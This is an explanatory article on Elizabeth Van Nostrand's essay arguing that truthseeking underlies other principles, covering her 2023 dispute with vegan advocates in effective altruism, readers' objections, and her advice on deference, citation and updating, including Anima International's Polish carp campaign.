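# "Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow": Elizabeth Van Nostrand's argument and the responses to it

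## The essay and the dispute over vegan advocacy that led to it

Elizabeth Van Nostrand published the essay *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow* on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 May 2024. She argues that people who want to do good must first practice "truthseeking", by which she means working to keep their beliefs in contact with reality, because no other principle can guide them if their picture of the world is badly wrong.

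Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then do it. Many of them lean towards consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, and Van Nostrand assumes at least a little of it in her readers. LessWrong belongs to the neighbouring rationalist community. According to a short history on the EA Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009, starting with his own posts from an earlier group blog. LessWrong now describes itself as a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. The two groups overlap, and writers often post the same piece on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, where readers vote on it and argue about it in the comments.

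Van Nostrand signs her forum posts "Elizabeth" and writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, where much of her work is checking other people's sources. LessWrong's *Epistemic Spot Check* page credits her with inventing the epistemic spot check, which means checking a few claims from a book to judge how far to trust the rest. For her *Review of Examine.com's vitamin write-ups*, she recruited a graduate student to check the well-regarded supplement site in the same way. She also reviews research for paying clients. *What can a covid test tell you?* came out of a job for people who wanted very cautious quarantine rules.

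Moderators on both forums "curated" the 2024 essay, meaning that they picked it out for wider attention. Oliver Habryka curated it on LessWrong, and Will Howard curated it on the EA Forum in October 2024. By mid-2026 it had 278 points on LessWrong. The site's users also vote each year on which posts have held up best, and the essay is among the 50 they chose from the 4,826 written in 2024. The two people who reviewed it for that vote both liked it, but one wanted fewer examples in greater depth and the other found parts of it unfocused.

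Habryka called the essay a capstone to a series Van Nostrand had been writing about how EA handles evidence. The most contested piece in that series was about vegans.

### The charges of 2023

Van Nostrand had noticed young effective altruists going vegan without considering nutrition, and some of them suffered for it. She set up a project that got dozens of vegans tested and onto supplements, and she wrote up the results. She did not oppose veganism. She held that the diet has drawbacks, including for health, that people can often but not always solve the health problems, and that none of this settles the moral question about animals. She wrote about the replies she got in *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem*, posted on 28 September 2023.

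Van Nostrand argued that vegan advocacy within EA had pushed falsehoods and punished people for looking into unwelcome questions. She thought that few people believed the bad arguments, but that they made the subject so tiring that people stopped raising it in public, and newcomers then heard the moral case for veganism without the practical one. She wrote "advocacy" more often than "advocates" because she blamed a system made up mostly of well-meaning people. She admitted that her examples came largely from comments on her own posts and were not a representative sample, but argued that this was fair because good comments do not cancel out bad ones.

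The most serious charge was suppression. Van Nostrand wrote that a small, loud group of advocates say openly that people should keep quiet about true things that lead to bad outcomes. Her main example was a commenter named Martín Soto. More often, she wrote, a critic briefly calls a claim false and then dwells on the harm it will do to animals. Rockwell, who led the New York EA group at the time, told her she was wrong about one study and promised a counter-argument, but three months later Van Nostrand had not found it.

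Other advocates left comments attacking her for claims she had explicitly denied in her posts. When she pointed to the denials, they stopped replying.

Vague implication was harder to identify precisely. Her example was Wilkox, a doctor whose reply to one of her posts had received the most votes on LessWrong. Over more than 13 comments, she established that he agreed vegans can develop deficiencies, agreed that the deficiencies can make them ill, and thought the survey figures she relied on were if anything too low. They disagreed only about how much this mattered. She wrote that each such exchange might count as a success, but that together they made it much harder to say anything about the subject.

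She also objected to citations that advocates offered casually and dropped under challenge. In her view, if a source is good, readers should move towards the view of the person citing it, and if it turns out to be bad, that person should adjust their own view.

Two more of her charges concerned events in the 2010s. She wrote that animal advocates derailed so many of EA's Facebook conversations about diet and health that after a year or two people stopped having them in public. She also wrote that Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, had for years recommended leafleting based on numbers that she and others had criticised. By her account, its staff conceded in private that the estimate was imperfect, but disavowed the numbers publicly only after a hostile article appeared in late 2016.

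She accompanied several of the charges with examples of similar-looking comments that she thought were fair. One writer had asked on the EA Forum whether to withhold bad reviews of vegan restaurants for the animals' sake. The replies were overwhelmingly against withholding them, and she counted the thread as a success.

### Vegan cat food

Van Nostrand's most detailed example involving citations was "Getting Cats Vegan is Possible and Imperative", a post by Karthik Sekar, a vegan author and data scientist at a plant-based meat company. She picked the source that looked strongest among the many he cited, a review article, and read the studies behind it. Only four of those studies, covering 39 cats in total, used blood tests instead of owners' reports. More than half of those cats ate vegetarian food, although they were listed in a table labelled vegan. The one randomised trial had no group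 of cats on a meat diet.

Sekar conceded that the article did not make a strong or clear case, and he offered a different paper. Van Nostrand rejected that one too, because the owners in it had a motive to report good results and the paper reported very little. He then argued from biochemistry that cats break food down into molecules and build their bodies out of those, so meat could be necessary only if it contained a nutrient found nowhere else, or if cats could digest it in a way they cannot digest plants. He concluded that any plant-based food would do if it met the guidelines of AAFCO, the American body that sets standards for pet food. Van Nostrand replied that AAFCO itself does not regard meeting its guidelines as necessarily enough. Sekar did not defend the guidelines, but he remained sure that the diet would work.

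She thought Sekar's final position, "Vegan cat food meets these numbers, and the numbers are sufficient", was a respectable claim, especially since he had called for randomised trials. But she complained that he could have stated it at the start and saved her hours of reading.

Sekar can be read more charitably. He admitted the flaw in his source when Van Nostrand showed it to him, and people often hold a belief for several reasons, so losing one paper need not change their minds much. Van Nostrand allows for this when she says the bet may be very small. She even praises another commenter who offered a weak study, admitted its limits when pressed, and retreated to a more modest claim. Sekar, however, replaced each failed piece of support with a new one without lowering his confidence. That difference is real, though perhaps smaller than her tone suggests.

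### Martín Soto's objection

After Soto criticised her first report on nutrition testing, she asked him directly whether he thought it acceptable to share true information about vegan nutrition. In her summary, he thought "naive" veganism, where people change their diet without learning about supplements, was a made-up problem, and he wanted to suppress public discussion of nutritional problems on plant-only diets. She also reported that he thought the harm to people who do veganism badly mattered less than the harm to the animals they would otherwise eat. She respected him for stating that trade-off openly but did not trust his weighing of the harms, because under his policy nobody would find out how many vegans were getting ill.

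Soto replied under Van Nostrand's post that she had strongly misrepresented him, and he asked her to remove the passages about him until they had cleared the matter up. He wrote that "made-up" overstated his view, and that people could find out privately who was falling ill. He also said his trade-off covered more than vegans and farm animals, because he thought the effect of such posts on the community's ethics and habits of thought might be worse than the animal suffering its members' current diets cause.

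Readers disagreed. A LessWrong commenter, jimrandomh, compared the texts and found Van Nostrand's summaries accurate. He accused Soto of deliberately confusing the issue, and quoted a passage in which Soto doubted that the community was ready for a general policy of plainly stating true facts. Another commenter, Slapstick, read both threads and sided with Soto, arguing that thinking one post, framed in one way, probably does more harm than good is very different from wanting a rule against the topic. Votes on Soto's protest were heavily against him.

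Van Nostrand proposed something like a wager. She would add Soto's disclaimer and poll the readers. If they found her inaccurate, she would delete the section and rethink the whole post. If they found his clarifications uninformative, he would accept some meaningful penalty. Soto declined, saying that people who only skimmed would vote from a general dislike of vegans. He added that three people had privately told him they agreed with him. On 3 October she linked to his objection in the post, stood by her summary, and warned readers that she saw his comments in the dispute as further examples of the behaviour she was describing.

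That warning is a weak point in her case. Objections can waste readers' time, but if someone's protest that she has misdescribed him counts as more evidence for her description, it is hard to see what he could say that would count against it.

The post later came up for LessWrong's yearly vote, and one reviewer voted against it at maximum strength after spot-checking the Soto section. The reviewer called the "made-up problem" line clearly false and said that a post mainly about other people's views has to get those views right. In the reviewer's reading, Soto had expressed an ordinary opinion, roughly that Van Nostrand's statements were true but her way of presenting them would have bad consequences. The reviewer also rejected her account of Wilkox, who seemed to the reviewer to be thinking through a strong framing that she had introduced. Wilkox listed six places where he thought she had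 misdescribed her sources.

The critics are right about the "made-up" line. Soto had told a commenter in the original thread that he did not doubt their story of a vegan group where nobody mentioned vitamin B12, only that his own experience had been completely different. The charge of suppression is harder to dismiss. Soto never proposed silence on the whole subject, but, as jimrandomh pointed out, results shared only in private do not get discussed publicly. Soto did want some true findings handled according to their likely effects. Van Nostrand was attacking that attitude, though she overstated how far he took it.

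### Two disputes over data

In her reply to Soto, Van Nostrand had relied on a survey by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates. She wrote that about 20% of vegetarians and vegans quit for health reasons, which suggested that Soto's approach would fail by his own standards. A commenter pointed out that Faunalytics had asked former vegetarians and vegans whether they had experienced certain health problems while on the diet, not whether those problems had made them quit. Someone who felt depressed as a vegan but gave up the diet after leaving a vegan partner would be counted the same way as someone who quit because of depression.

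Van Nostrand missed the point at first. When the commenter raised it again, she agreed that her summary was wrong, thanked them for persisting, and promptly corrected the post on 4 October. In the new version, she estimated that 20% of vegetarians and vegans develop health issues, based on reported problems and on improvements after quitting. She thought the figure conservative but warned that it depended on her assumptions. The correction weakened her argument somewhat, because a count of people with health problems does not show how many people leave the movement. Another commenter distrusted the data altogether, since people who quit out of inconvenience may prefer to remember a medical reason.

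The second dispute concerned the Adventist Health Study-2, which follows members of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, many of whom eat little or no meat. Van Nostrand complained that several people had cited it as a "pseudo-RCT" in favour of veganism, which she called deeply misleading. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns treatments at random, but people in this study chose their own diets. She had also written elsewhere that, among women, vegans did worse than every group except omnivores.

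Natália, one of the commenters she had linked, objected that she had never used the term and had presented the evidence as weak. She also argued that Van Nostrand was ranking diets on differences too small to be meaningful. Over the whole sample, vegans died at 0.85 times the rate of omnivores, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.01. Among men, the ratio was 0.72 for vegans and 0.73 for people who ate fish but no other meat, and both intervals were entirely below 1 (no difference from omnivores). Among women, the intervals for all four low-meat or meatless diets included 1. Natália then treated the four results for women as if they came from four studies of a single diet, and found no statistical sign that the diets differed.

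Van Nostrand granted that Natália had explicitly said the study was not a long-term RCT. But she maintained that the argument Natália quoted made sense only if someone had assigned the diets, and that her own complaint was about how people used the study, whatever they called it. In an edit, she acknowledged that noise swamps most of the differences. She said her point was that advocates had presented very weak evidence as strong, and that anyone who did treat it as strong would have to favour a different diet. That is a coherent reply to someone who oversells the study, but Natália's comment does not obviously do that, and Natália's objection is correct on the figures for women.

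### Punishment, tone and the wider post

Some replies on the EA Forum questioned the essay's overall framing. One reader asked what evidence Van Nostrand had that advocates punished anyone. She answered that, when it came to punishing people for investigations in particular, she had strong evidence only of aggressive, time-consuming comments, which is much milder than "punished" suggests. She also relayed a report from Habryka, who had helped organise EA's 2015 conference, that an animal rights group had threatened to disrupt the event if it served meat.

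Another reader found the tone combative. Van Nostrand agreed that the post was inflammatory and compared it to pulling out a splinter, which hurts more at first but lets the swelling go down. A third reader thought that meat-eaters have biases at least as strong, and that a post about only one side's failings gives a lopsided picture.

A commenter on LessWrong argued that if a well-supplemented vegan diet does very little harm to health, most of the remarks Van Nostrand quoted look like reasonable impatience with a small problem. Part of her evidence about how people argue therefore depends on who is right about nutrition, though not all of it, since answering a claim nobody made is a fault whatever the facts about iron and B12.

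Van Nostrand chose vegan advocates as her first case because their methods were easy to see, and she promised that her next post would be a wider, shallower survey of similar failures across EA. Two months later she wrote that she had drafted much of it but had slowed down, and she worried that she had broken a promise to the vegan advocates she had singled out. The May 2024 essay is a changed version of that survey. It has at least 20 examples, most from within EA and few longer than a paragraph, and covers both work she admires and work she criticises. She sent a draft to every person or organisation she mentioned unfavourably, and to most of those she praised.

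Van Nostrand later judged that the 2023 post had not achieved its purpose. She had wanted readers to use vegan advocacy as an unusually clear example of a deep problem in EA, so that they could understand the problem and remove it at the root. As far as she knew, only she had tried to do this, with little visible effect, though she allowed that others might be doing so privately. One reader did comment under the post that AI safety campaigners were becoming less rigorous in the same way, and many others voted in agreement. Another reader then asked why they agreed, when the only example anyone had offered did not show the problem. Tamay also cites her on vegan advocacy in *Tamay's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread about standards in advocacy, but as a contrast with the rest of EA's advocacy, much of which Tamay considers reasonably thoughtful and truth-seeking.

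## The argument that truthseeking comes first

Suppose that a little inaccuracy about nutrition really would spare a great many animals. It is not obvious why someone who cares about animals should object to it. Van Nostrand's answer takes up only a few sentences at the start of *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*, and she calls the rest of the essay mostly a bunch of pointers. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

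1. Anyone who acts for the sake of a goal needs beliefs accurate enough to connect the action with the goal. Without them, Van Nostrand writes, she "might as well be pushing buttons at random".
2. Accurate beliefs are hard to get and easy to lose. Finding things out takes work even when nobody interferes, other people often have reasons to mislead, and knowledge wears away by itself.
3. So people have to keep working at their contact with reality. They cannot get it once and then rely on it.
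4. Every principle that judges acts by their results depends on that work. Truthseeking is therefore the "meta principle", without which "(consequentialist) principles are meaningless".

The word in brackets is hers, and it limits the claim to people who care at least partly about results. She finds the conclusion as intuitive as the claim that people need air to live. She says many people she has talked to disagree, or agree in the abstract but put something else first when it matters.

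### Truth as a substrate

The image in the title comes from a 2023 exchange under Van Nostrand's post on vegan advocacy. She asked a commenter, Tristan Williams, why he thought veganism was easier to sustain emotionally than just eating fewer animal products. He told her about a vegan in his university EA group who was offered macaroni cheese, worked out that he would do more good by eating it and donating the money he saved, and still refused. Williams thought he was right to refuse, because people who allow themselves cheese tend to keep adding foods until they are mostly back to their old diet. He wanted people to feel about eating animals roughly what they feel about harming children.

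Van Nostrand replied that she felt the same way about truth. She said respect for it was "the substrate that all good things grow from", not just a tactic for reaching some greater good. She warned that people who give it up for short-term gains will end up with nothing of value, however good the trade looked.

Van Nostrand did not claim to have proved this. She also found respect for life a compelling foundation, and was unsure whether she would want to live in a world where truth had decisively won out over it. Her gut feeling was that a truthful world could learn to value life more easily than a life-valuing world could learn to value truth, but she had no good answer for anyone who disagreed. Williams also had doubts, because if people are not innately good, a perfectly honest world might still contain many who openly want to hurt others. This limits the argument, since accurate beliefs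 make cruel people more effective too. In *Love, Reverence, and Life*, a later dialogue between the two, Van Nostrand challenged him in turn, saying she could use reverence for life to argue for every side of every issue.

She also held up Williams's original comment as a model, quoting it in full in *Truthseeking when your disagreements lie in moral philosophy* (2023). The comment has no citations and few checkable facts. She admired Williams for saying clearly what he believed and what his belief rested on, heading off likely misreadings, hedging his factual claims and admitting that much of it was only a theory. She wrote that the best truthseeking is sometimes sharing beliefs sincerely so that others can understand them, which is different from justifying them.

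Van Nostrand's choice of Williams is revealing because he was hoping for an attitude to meat that "in some sense refuses the debate". She was praising the way he explained his belief to someone who did not share it, whatever the belief implied about debate. In this sense of the word, people with no studies to cite can still be truthseeking, which makes truthseeking a more plausible first principle than a constant demand for evidence would be.

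### How much contact is enough?

The comparison with air exposes a gap in the argument, because something can be necessary without mattering more than everything else. People die without air, but they breathe as much as they need and get on with their lives. Van Nostrand's wording leaves room for this, since she writes of "enough" contact with reality and, in her conclusion, of "sufficient" contact. Philosophers who rate truth very highly can accept the point too. In *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, Duncan Pritchard treats the idea that truth should trump all practical, ethical and aesthetic considerations as an implausible implication to be avoided.

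An example with invented numbers (not Van Nostrand's) illustrates the gap. A group has to choose between two projects, one that does 100 units of good and one that does none. It picks the right one with probability 0.9, so it can expect to do 90 units of good. Suppose it then spreads a flattering falsehood about its work. New members and money make the group 20% bigger, so the right project now does 120 units of good, but the members also become worse judges. If their probability of choosing correctly falls to 0.7, the expected good falls to 0.7 × 120 = 84 units. If it falls only to 0.8, the expected good rises to 96. The group breaks even at a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75.

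The answer changes if the wrong project does as much harm as the right one does good. The honest group can expect 90 − 10 = 80, while the larger group with an accuracy of 0.8 can expect 96 − 24 = 72, so a trade that was worthwhile before no longer is. At an accuracy of 0.5, the expected result is zero, however big the group grows. This is Van Nostrand's case of pushing buttons at random, and she is plainly right that nothing else is worth having in that case until the beliefs improve. Most groups are presumably more accurate than that.

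The timing of the distortion also matters. *Tensions in Truthseeking*, an older LessWrong post by Raymond Arnold, describes people who think that launching a start-up confidently matters more than knowing its real chances. One commenter objected that good founders reject most of their ideas, and that overconfidence would make them choose the wrong one. Arnold agreed that overconfidence harms the choice, but thought that most people probably do well to become overconfident once they have committed. With the numbers above, a group that chose honestly and exaggerated only afterwards could expect 0.9 × 120 = 108, the best result so far. But groups rarely choose only once, because people who have talked themselves into a plan still have to decide when to give it up.

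### Damage that nobody sees

The four steps therefore do not show that truthseeking should win whenever it conflicts with something else. To show that, Van Nostrand needs another premise, which she gave in her 2023 post on vegan advocacy. She wrote there that there can be no consequentialist argument for lying to yourself or your allies, because nobody can calculate results accurately without the truth. Her 2024 essay opens with a tweet that makes the point as a joke: "First they came for the epistemology/we don't know what happened after that." In the example, the group has to estimate how far its accuracy will fall using the same judgment it is distorting, so it may predict 0.8 and a gain when the real figure is 0.7 and a loss.

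Her best evidence comes from her nutrition work. After she wrote about the young vegans, older members of EA began emailing her to say that they had not been getting the right tests either. She explains that she had not known because she did not talk to them in private and nobody could discuss the subject in public. The emails show that this silence had hidden some cases, but they give little indication of how many there were or how ill anyone became.

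The premise is most convincing for self-deception, since people who believe their own exaggerations have no reason to look for the harm they cause. Deliberate liars who keep track of the truth can more easily notice it, as Van Nostrand acknowledges in a later example about a doctor and his cancer drug.

The premise is weaker as a general claim. Outsiders can uncover some of the damage by checking figures and running trials. Hidden harm is also not necessarily large, and a group that cannot tell how much harm a falsehood does cannot tell whether it outweighs the benefit. Bluntness does hidden harm too, such as putting off people who would otherwise have joined. Taken too far, the premise would condemn any departure from the truth regardless of the results, because a lack of visible harm would only suggest that the harm was well hidden.

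The comments on *Why Truth?*, a 2006 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, contain a small counterexample, which is a coherent consequentialist argument for lying to yourself. A reader asked about job candidates who overrate their chances and interview better for it. Another reader answered that the benefit probably comes from seeming confident, which a candidate might manage without the false belief, but conceded that self-deception may be the easiest way and that this particular error may do little harm.

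The claim that "there can be no consequentialist argument" is therefore too strong, but a community still has good reason to be suspicious by default of trading accuracy for influence. People who want to make such a trade are usually badly placed to estimate its harm, so someone with no stake in it should make the estimate. Williams mentioned a similar idea when he imagined a vegan government denying that the diet carried any health risk. He said a utilitarian could reply that the government should have followed something like rule utilitarianism, which means keeping to rules that generally have good results instead of calculating each case separately. He was unsure of his own position.

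### Exceptions and closing rules

Van Nostrand chose the word "allies" deliberately, so her ban does not cover lying to Nazis about who is in the attic. She considers it at least defensible, and sometimes admirable, for animal advocates to lie their way into a slaughterhouse to film it, though she calls this a declaration of war. She accepts that this makes it morally very important who counts as an enemy. She allows that someone might argue for lying to oneself or one's allies on grounds other than results, such as duty or virtue, but she expects such arguments to be narrow or wrong.

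The exception for enemies fits her reasoning, because people can deceive an opponent without distorting their own information. It is harder to apply in public, where friends and enemies read the same statements.

Van Nostrand closes the 2024 essay with two rules. People should move towards more contact with reality, in whatever way makes sense for them, and they should admit when they are not doing so in some particular matter. The rules are much less demanding than the title suggests. For instance, she admires start-up founders who beg for harsh criticism of their products, but says she does not behave like that in every part of her own life and thinks that is fine. The second rule also partly answers the worry about hidden damage, because a group that admits to rounding up its figures has at least told its members where the inaccuracy is.

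### Duty, usefulness and curiosity

In his essay, Yudkowsky asks why anyone should care about truth. He gives three motives and thinks each leads people to look for different things. People who value truth because it is useful will rank questions by how much the answers could change their choices. They can also test their beliefs against results, since an aeroplane that falls out of the sky shows that its designer made a mistake. Curious people follow whatever intrigues them, but they may not stay to verify an answer once it no longer feels mysterious. People who feel a duty to seek truth tend to think that others share the duty, and may castigate those who deliberately avoid the truth.

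He distrusts duty as a motive. He warns that people who treat rationality as a moral obligation can reach a wrong answer and then protest that they followed the proper procedure, instead of learning from the mistake. He thinks all three motives are necessary, but if he had to call one the most fundamental, he would choose curiosity.

Van Nostrand's four steps justify truthseeking only by its usefulness. By that standard, many truths are not worth the effort of finding, because they would not change what anyone does. Her reply to Williams goes further and values truth as more than a tool, and when she tells all effective altruists to stand up for their shared stock of honest information, she is appealing to duty. *Why Truth?* is a useful warning here. Someone who argues that truth matters because of its results should be willing to ask whether a particular dispute over citations was worth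 the time. Her central argument does not appeal to curiosity, although she does advise readers to cultivate "a love of the merely real".

### Replies to the argument

Van Nostrand says in her introduction that the essay "was supposed to be a grand post" explaining her belief. Ruby, one of the two people who reviewed it for LessWrong's yearly vote, wanted that post, with "clear articulations of the thing I feel is true and important". Ruby liked the title more than the contents and guessed that the writing didn't fully convey the ideas. The complaint is fair, because the central argument gets only about a paragraph and the clearest statement of the premise about hidden damage is in the 2023 post.

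The other reviewer took the essay to mean that nobody can "costlessly deprioritise truthseeking". This claim is weaker than saying that the other principles depend on truthseeking, and easier to defend. In the example with the two projects, the falsehood makes the group somewhat less accurate even when the trade is worthwhile overall.

A commenter on the essay shared a passage "allegedly from C.S. Lewis" as the same argument for a different virtue, probably his remark that courage is the form every virtue takes at the testing point. Van Nostrand called the passage beautiful but incorrect, because it leaves out the virtue in keeping yourself in situations where virtue is easy. She applies this to honesty too, advising people to save enough money that they can afford to be fired for speaking up.

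Other readers questioned what she was asking for. On the essay's EA Forum thread, Brad West argued that truthseeking also means generating ideas and testing disagreements by experiment, which take far more effort than criticism and are therefore rarer. She agreed that criticism is oversupplied, said she had tried to include positive examples, and invited him to write up the ones he had in mind. A commenter on the 2023 post had doubted that people have a general habit of truthseeking to encourage, arguing that they mostly seek truth where it serves their interests or their side. When this commenter corrected one side in a conflict, the other side applauded, then turned hostile as soon as its own errors came up. If that is typical, a community that praises truthseeking may only get better at spotting its opponents' mistakes.

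Van Nostrand left EA in 2024, feeling that nobody was heeding her warnings, and discussed her departure with Timothy, a friend who had stayed, in a podcast episode called *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*. The most direct challenge to her argument came after she left, in an October 2024 comment by Ariel Simnegar. Simnegar wrote that someone trying to maximise the good of everyone impartially should worry far more about a campaigner against veganism on Facebook than about a vegan who wrongly denies the health trade-offs. Simnegar added that effective altruists who promote kidney donation should be open about its risks too, but that nobody would sound the alarm if they said too little, because the recipient gains so much.

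One reply was that people are more likely to improve their own movement than a hostile one, and that bad habits among effective altruists would spread to the rest of their work. Its writer also thought effective altruists were especially prone to believing that the end justifies the means, as they had "painfully found out" about two years earlier, when the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor, collapsed. Another reply was that the movement should put integrity ahead of impact until it could be trusted with more power.

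Simnegar agreed that the disagreement was better described as integrity against impact, but would not put either first in every case. Simnegar would currently give another million dollars to an animal welfare fund before using it to set up a foundation to improve how effective altruists reason. A few mistaken vegans on Facebook did not seem important enough to change that, though many more cases that pointed to a deep problem might. Simnegar and Van Nostrand therefore disagree mostly about how much accuracy the movement is losing. Van Nostrand would answer that people who are losing accuracy are likely to underestimate the loss. That gives Simnegar a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show how large the loss is.

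## How communities lose knowledge without lying

*Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow* is mostly about how effective altruism loses accuracy, and Van Nostrand never tries to measure how much it is losing. Deliberate lying plays only a small part in her account. "Mustache-twirling epistemic villains are rare", she writes, and she thinks well-meaning people do most of the damage.

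### Deferring and delegating

Van Nostrand's first example is her own experience. Joining EA gave her a sense of clarity and purpose that she had not felt since a graduate school rejected her. A year later she heard about J-PAL, a promising research centre outside the movement, known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. She felt angry because she now had to go back to weighing several sources on the same subject. Nothing about J-PAL conflicted with her EA beliefs. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many EA donors follow, uses its data, and both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, give it money. She felt especially foolish because she had come to EA through development economics and must have made herself forget that other sources existed.

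She calls such authorities "epistemic daddies", a term she takes from a thread by Qiaochu Yuan. She thinks Yuan noticed something politer writers miss, which is that people sometimes want more than information to help them decide, and want an adult who will give them the right answer and tell them they have done well. She also thinks he gets a lot wrong, including his claim that mostly women feel this need.

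A LessWrong commenter suggested that some people are looking for "epistemic mommies" instead, who assure them they are on the right path and that mistakes are forgivable. A reply made a slightly different distinction, between an authority who gives people a strategy and one who praises the strategy they already have. Someone who got a strategy from a poor adviser can compare it with what other advisers say, but someone who wants reassurance will tend to choose whichever adviser approves.

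Van Nostrand's main objection to deference applies even when leaders are right. Suppose someone works on a health programme because a respected figure ranks it first, and then reads a study suggesting that it works badly. She could check whether the study undermined her reasons for the ranking if she had any of her own, but if she only took his conclusion, she can't tell whether he already knew about the study or whether it would change his mind. At worst, she can never change her own mind, or she keeps adopting the view of whoever last sounded confident. She also learns less from her work, because she has no reasoning of her own to check against the results.

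Van Nostrand therefore advises people to choose projects small enough to understand, which goes against EA's strong push towards the most important problem. She allows exceptions in settled fields, or when people trust an adviser enough and keep track of what thinking they have delegated.

Nobody can investigate everything, so she recommends delegating opinions. When she needs a laptop, she tells a knowledgeable friend what she wants it for, and he tells her what to buy and when, because he follows chip releases and past discounts. Her rules for doing this well are roughly these:

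- Know that you are relying on someone else's judgment, and tell other people that you are.
- Trust a particular person on a particular topic, and check their work when it is very surprising or the stakes are high.
- Notice if they change their mind, and keep a record of how their advice turns out.
- Use several people, especially for anything important.
- Keep the emotional rewards of trusting someone separate from your view of their accuracy, and take responsibility for the final decision.

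Telling others that a view is borrowed protects the whole group. Suppose each of three advisers is wrong one time in five. If they reach their views independently, all three will be wrong only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If two of them quietly copy the third, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, and a person who consults them cannot tell that they copied. Van Nostrand worries that such copying can lead a group to a consensus that no one actually believes.

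People who follow only the rule about surprise will miss errors that agree with what they already think. The rule about stakes should catch some of these errors. A record of past advice should catch others, but only in fields where results come in soon enough to compare with the advice.

### The honest doctor

Van Nostrand imagines a doctor who knows that his cancer drug works and is distraught about the patients who will suffer if the US Food and Drug Administration refuses to approve it. He would never falsify data, but in his own mind he might round the side effects down and the improvements up. Or he might be scrupulous while his assistants do the rounding, which makes him even more confident in the drug because he does not know that they have altered the data.

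Van Nostrand adds that a doctor who deliberately lied to the FDA but kept track of the real figures might discover that the side effects were too severe even for him to accept. If he has deceived himself instead, at best the FDA catches the error after some unnecessary deaths, and a subtle error may spread indefinitely.

The example is a weak defence of liars, because the liar corrects himself only if he still cares about the patients, and everyone who relies on him has the wrong figures until he does. But it does support her advice to "care less about intent" and more about whether something brings people closer to reality, since a community that looks only for liars will miss this doctor.

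Double-blind trials guard against bias in medicine without depending on anyone's honesty. Neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so they cannot easily skew the results in its favour. Van Nostrand relies more on people speaking up. She wants readers who see a substantial flaw in a post to point it out, or at least ask a question, even though others may dismiss the resulting argument as drama. Managers can make speaking up safer by paying well and promising generous severance regardless of how an employee leaves.

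One LessWrong reader, Kylie, admitted to often skipping past flawed posts out of a kind of perfectionism, because Kylie felt a reply had to set out every flaw, explain how each one affected the post's conclusions and answer likely objections in advance. Kylie decided that getting comfortable with quicker, less complete replies would do more good.

Van Nostrand also thinks it is a public service to collect someone's contradictory statements in one place, since each may look harmless by itself. Her example is a post by Ozzie Gooen about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She says sources would improve the post, but not enough that she would have delayed it, and she offered Gooen money to hire someone to find the evidence. That is a lenient standard for a post criticising a named person, especially from someone so strict about citations elsewhere.

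### Citing papers nobody believes

She is most annoyed when writers cite sources that they will neither defend nor change their minds over, as happened with the papers on vegan cat food. This misleads readers who do not check the sources and takes up a lot of time for those who do. She asks people, as "a personal favor", to cite only sources they believe in. The sources need not be perfect, and writers can mention important flaws at the start. They can also cite nothing and say they are assuming the claim.

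A commenter who works in machine learning admitted doing the opposite. The commenter thought that most papers in the field are poor and that nobody can or will check them or write reviews of them, so researchers form their beliefs from many unreliable papers and their own experience. When asked for a citation, the commenter searches for papers that make the claim and cites those. The commenter believes that many colleagues have more or less given up on citing work they trust. Someone asked how this affected progress in the field but got no answer.

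The researcher's beliefs may be reasonable, since many weak results can add up to a fairly strong one. But the citation gives the wrong reason for the belief. A reader who does not check the paper will think it established the claim by itself. Checking the paper and finding it worthless reveals nothing about whether the claim is true. Van Nostrand's rule would let the researcher write that the claim rests on experience and a lot of mediocre papers. But journals and reviewers might not accept that, and Van Nostrand does not say in her essay what to do about them.

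Kylie started citing much less after reading an earlier post by Van Nostrand on making arguments easy to check, and thought the resulting writing was easier to follow. Citing less suits a forum post, but readers still need some way to test its claims.

### The Polish carp campaign

Van Nostrand thinks everyone already agrees in the abstract that people should look for new information, so she keeps this part of her advice short. She tells readers to do some deep reading every year and to find out quickly whether their ideas work. She praises GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, for running experiments and publishing them. She also praises Anima International, an animal advocacy group that, by her account, stopped campaigning against the home slaughter of carp in Poland because its research showed that people "replaced carp with higher-accumulated-suffering fish".

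Jakub Stencel and Weronika Żurek are more hesitant in Anima's own account. About a quarter of Poles say they buy a live carp for Christmas Eve, and they usually kill it at home. In 2019, after pressure from Anima and others, seven large supermarket chains publicly committed to stop selling live fish. Żurek had just taken over the campaign and was planning its strategy for 2021 when she saw news that people were switching to other fish, including salmon. Farmed salmon eat large numbers of other fish, whereas carp eat mostly grain and soy.

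Anima commissioned a poll in which 25.5% of respondents planned to buy live carp. Of these, 47.1% said they would choose frozen carp if they could not get a live one, 23.9% said salmon and 21.2% said trout.

The team then modelled what would happen if its campaign made just 1% of live-carp buyers switch to the same weight of salmon. That is 40,000 kg of fish, or 20,000 carp at 2 kg each against 10,000 salmon at 4 kg each. The model also counted the fish used as feed and those that die early on the farm:

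- One carp costs 8 lives: the carp itself, 1 feed fish, 4 carp that die early and the 2 feed fish they eat.
- One salmon costs about 187 lives: the salmon itself, 147 feed fish, about half a salmon that dies early and the 39 or so feed fish which that half-salmon eats.

The carp therefore accounted for 160,000 deaths and the salmon for 1,870,000, an increase of 1,710,000. On these figures, about 11 carp buyers would have to give up fish altogether to offset each one who switched to salmon.

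Van Nostrand's summary overstates this research. The poll recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they buy, and the model counted deaths but not how much each fish suffers. In the EA Forum comments on Anima's post, one reader argued that carp farming might cause more suffering than salmon farming, because a kilogram of carp takes more time in farms and many more carp die early. Another pointed out that more demand for feed fish does not always increase the catch. Where a fishery has reached its quota, the catch stays the same, and in overfished waters heavier fishing can reduce it in the long run. This reader thought it was right to remain uncertain whether the campaign did good or harm, and a reply from Anima largely agreed.

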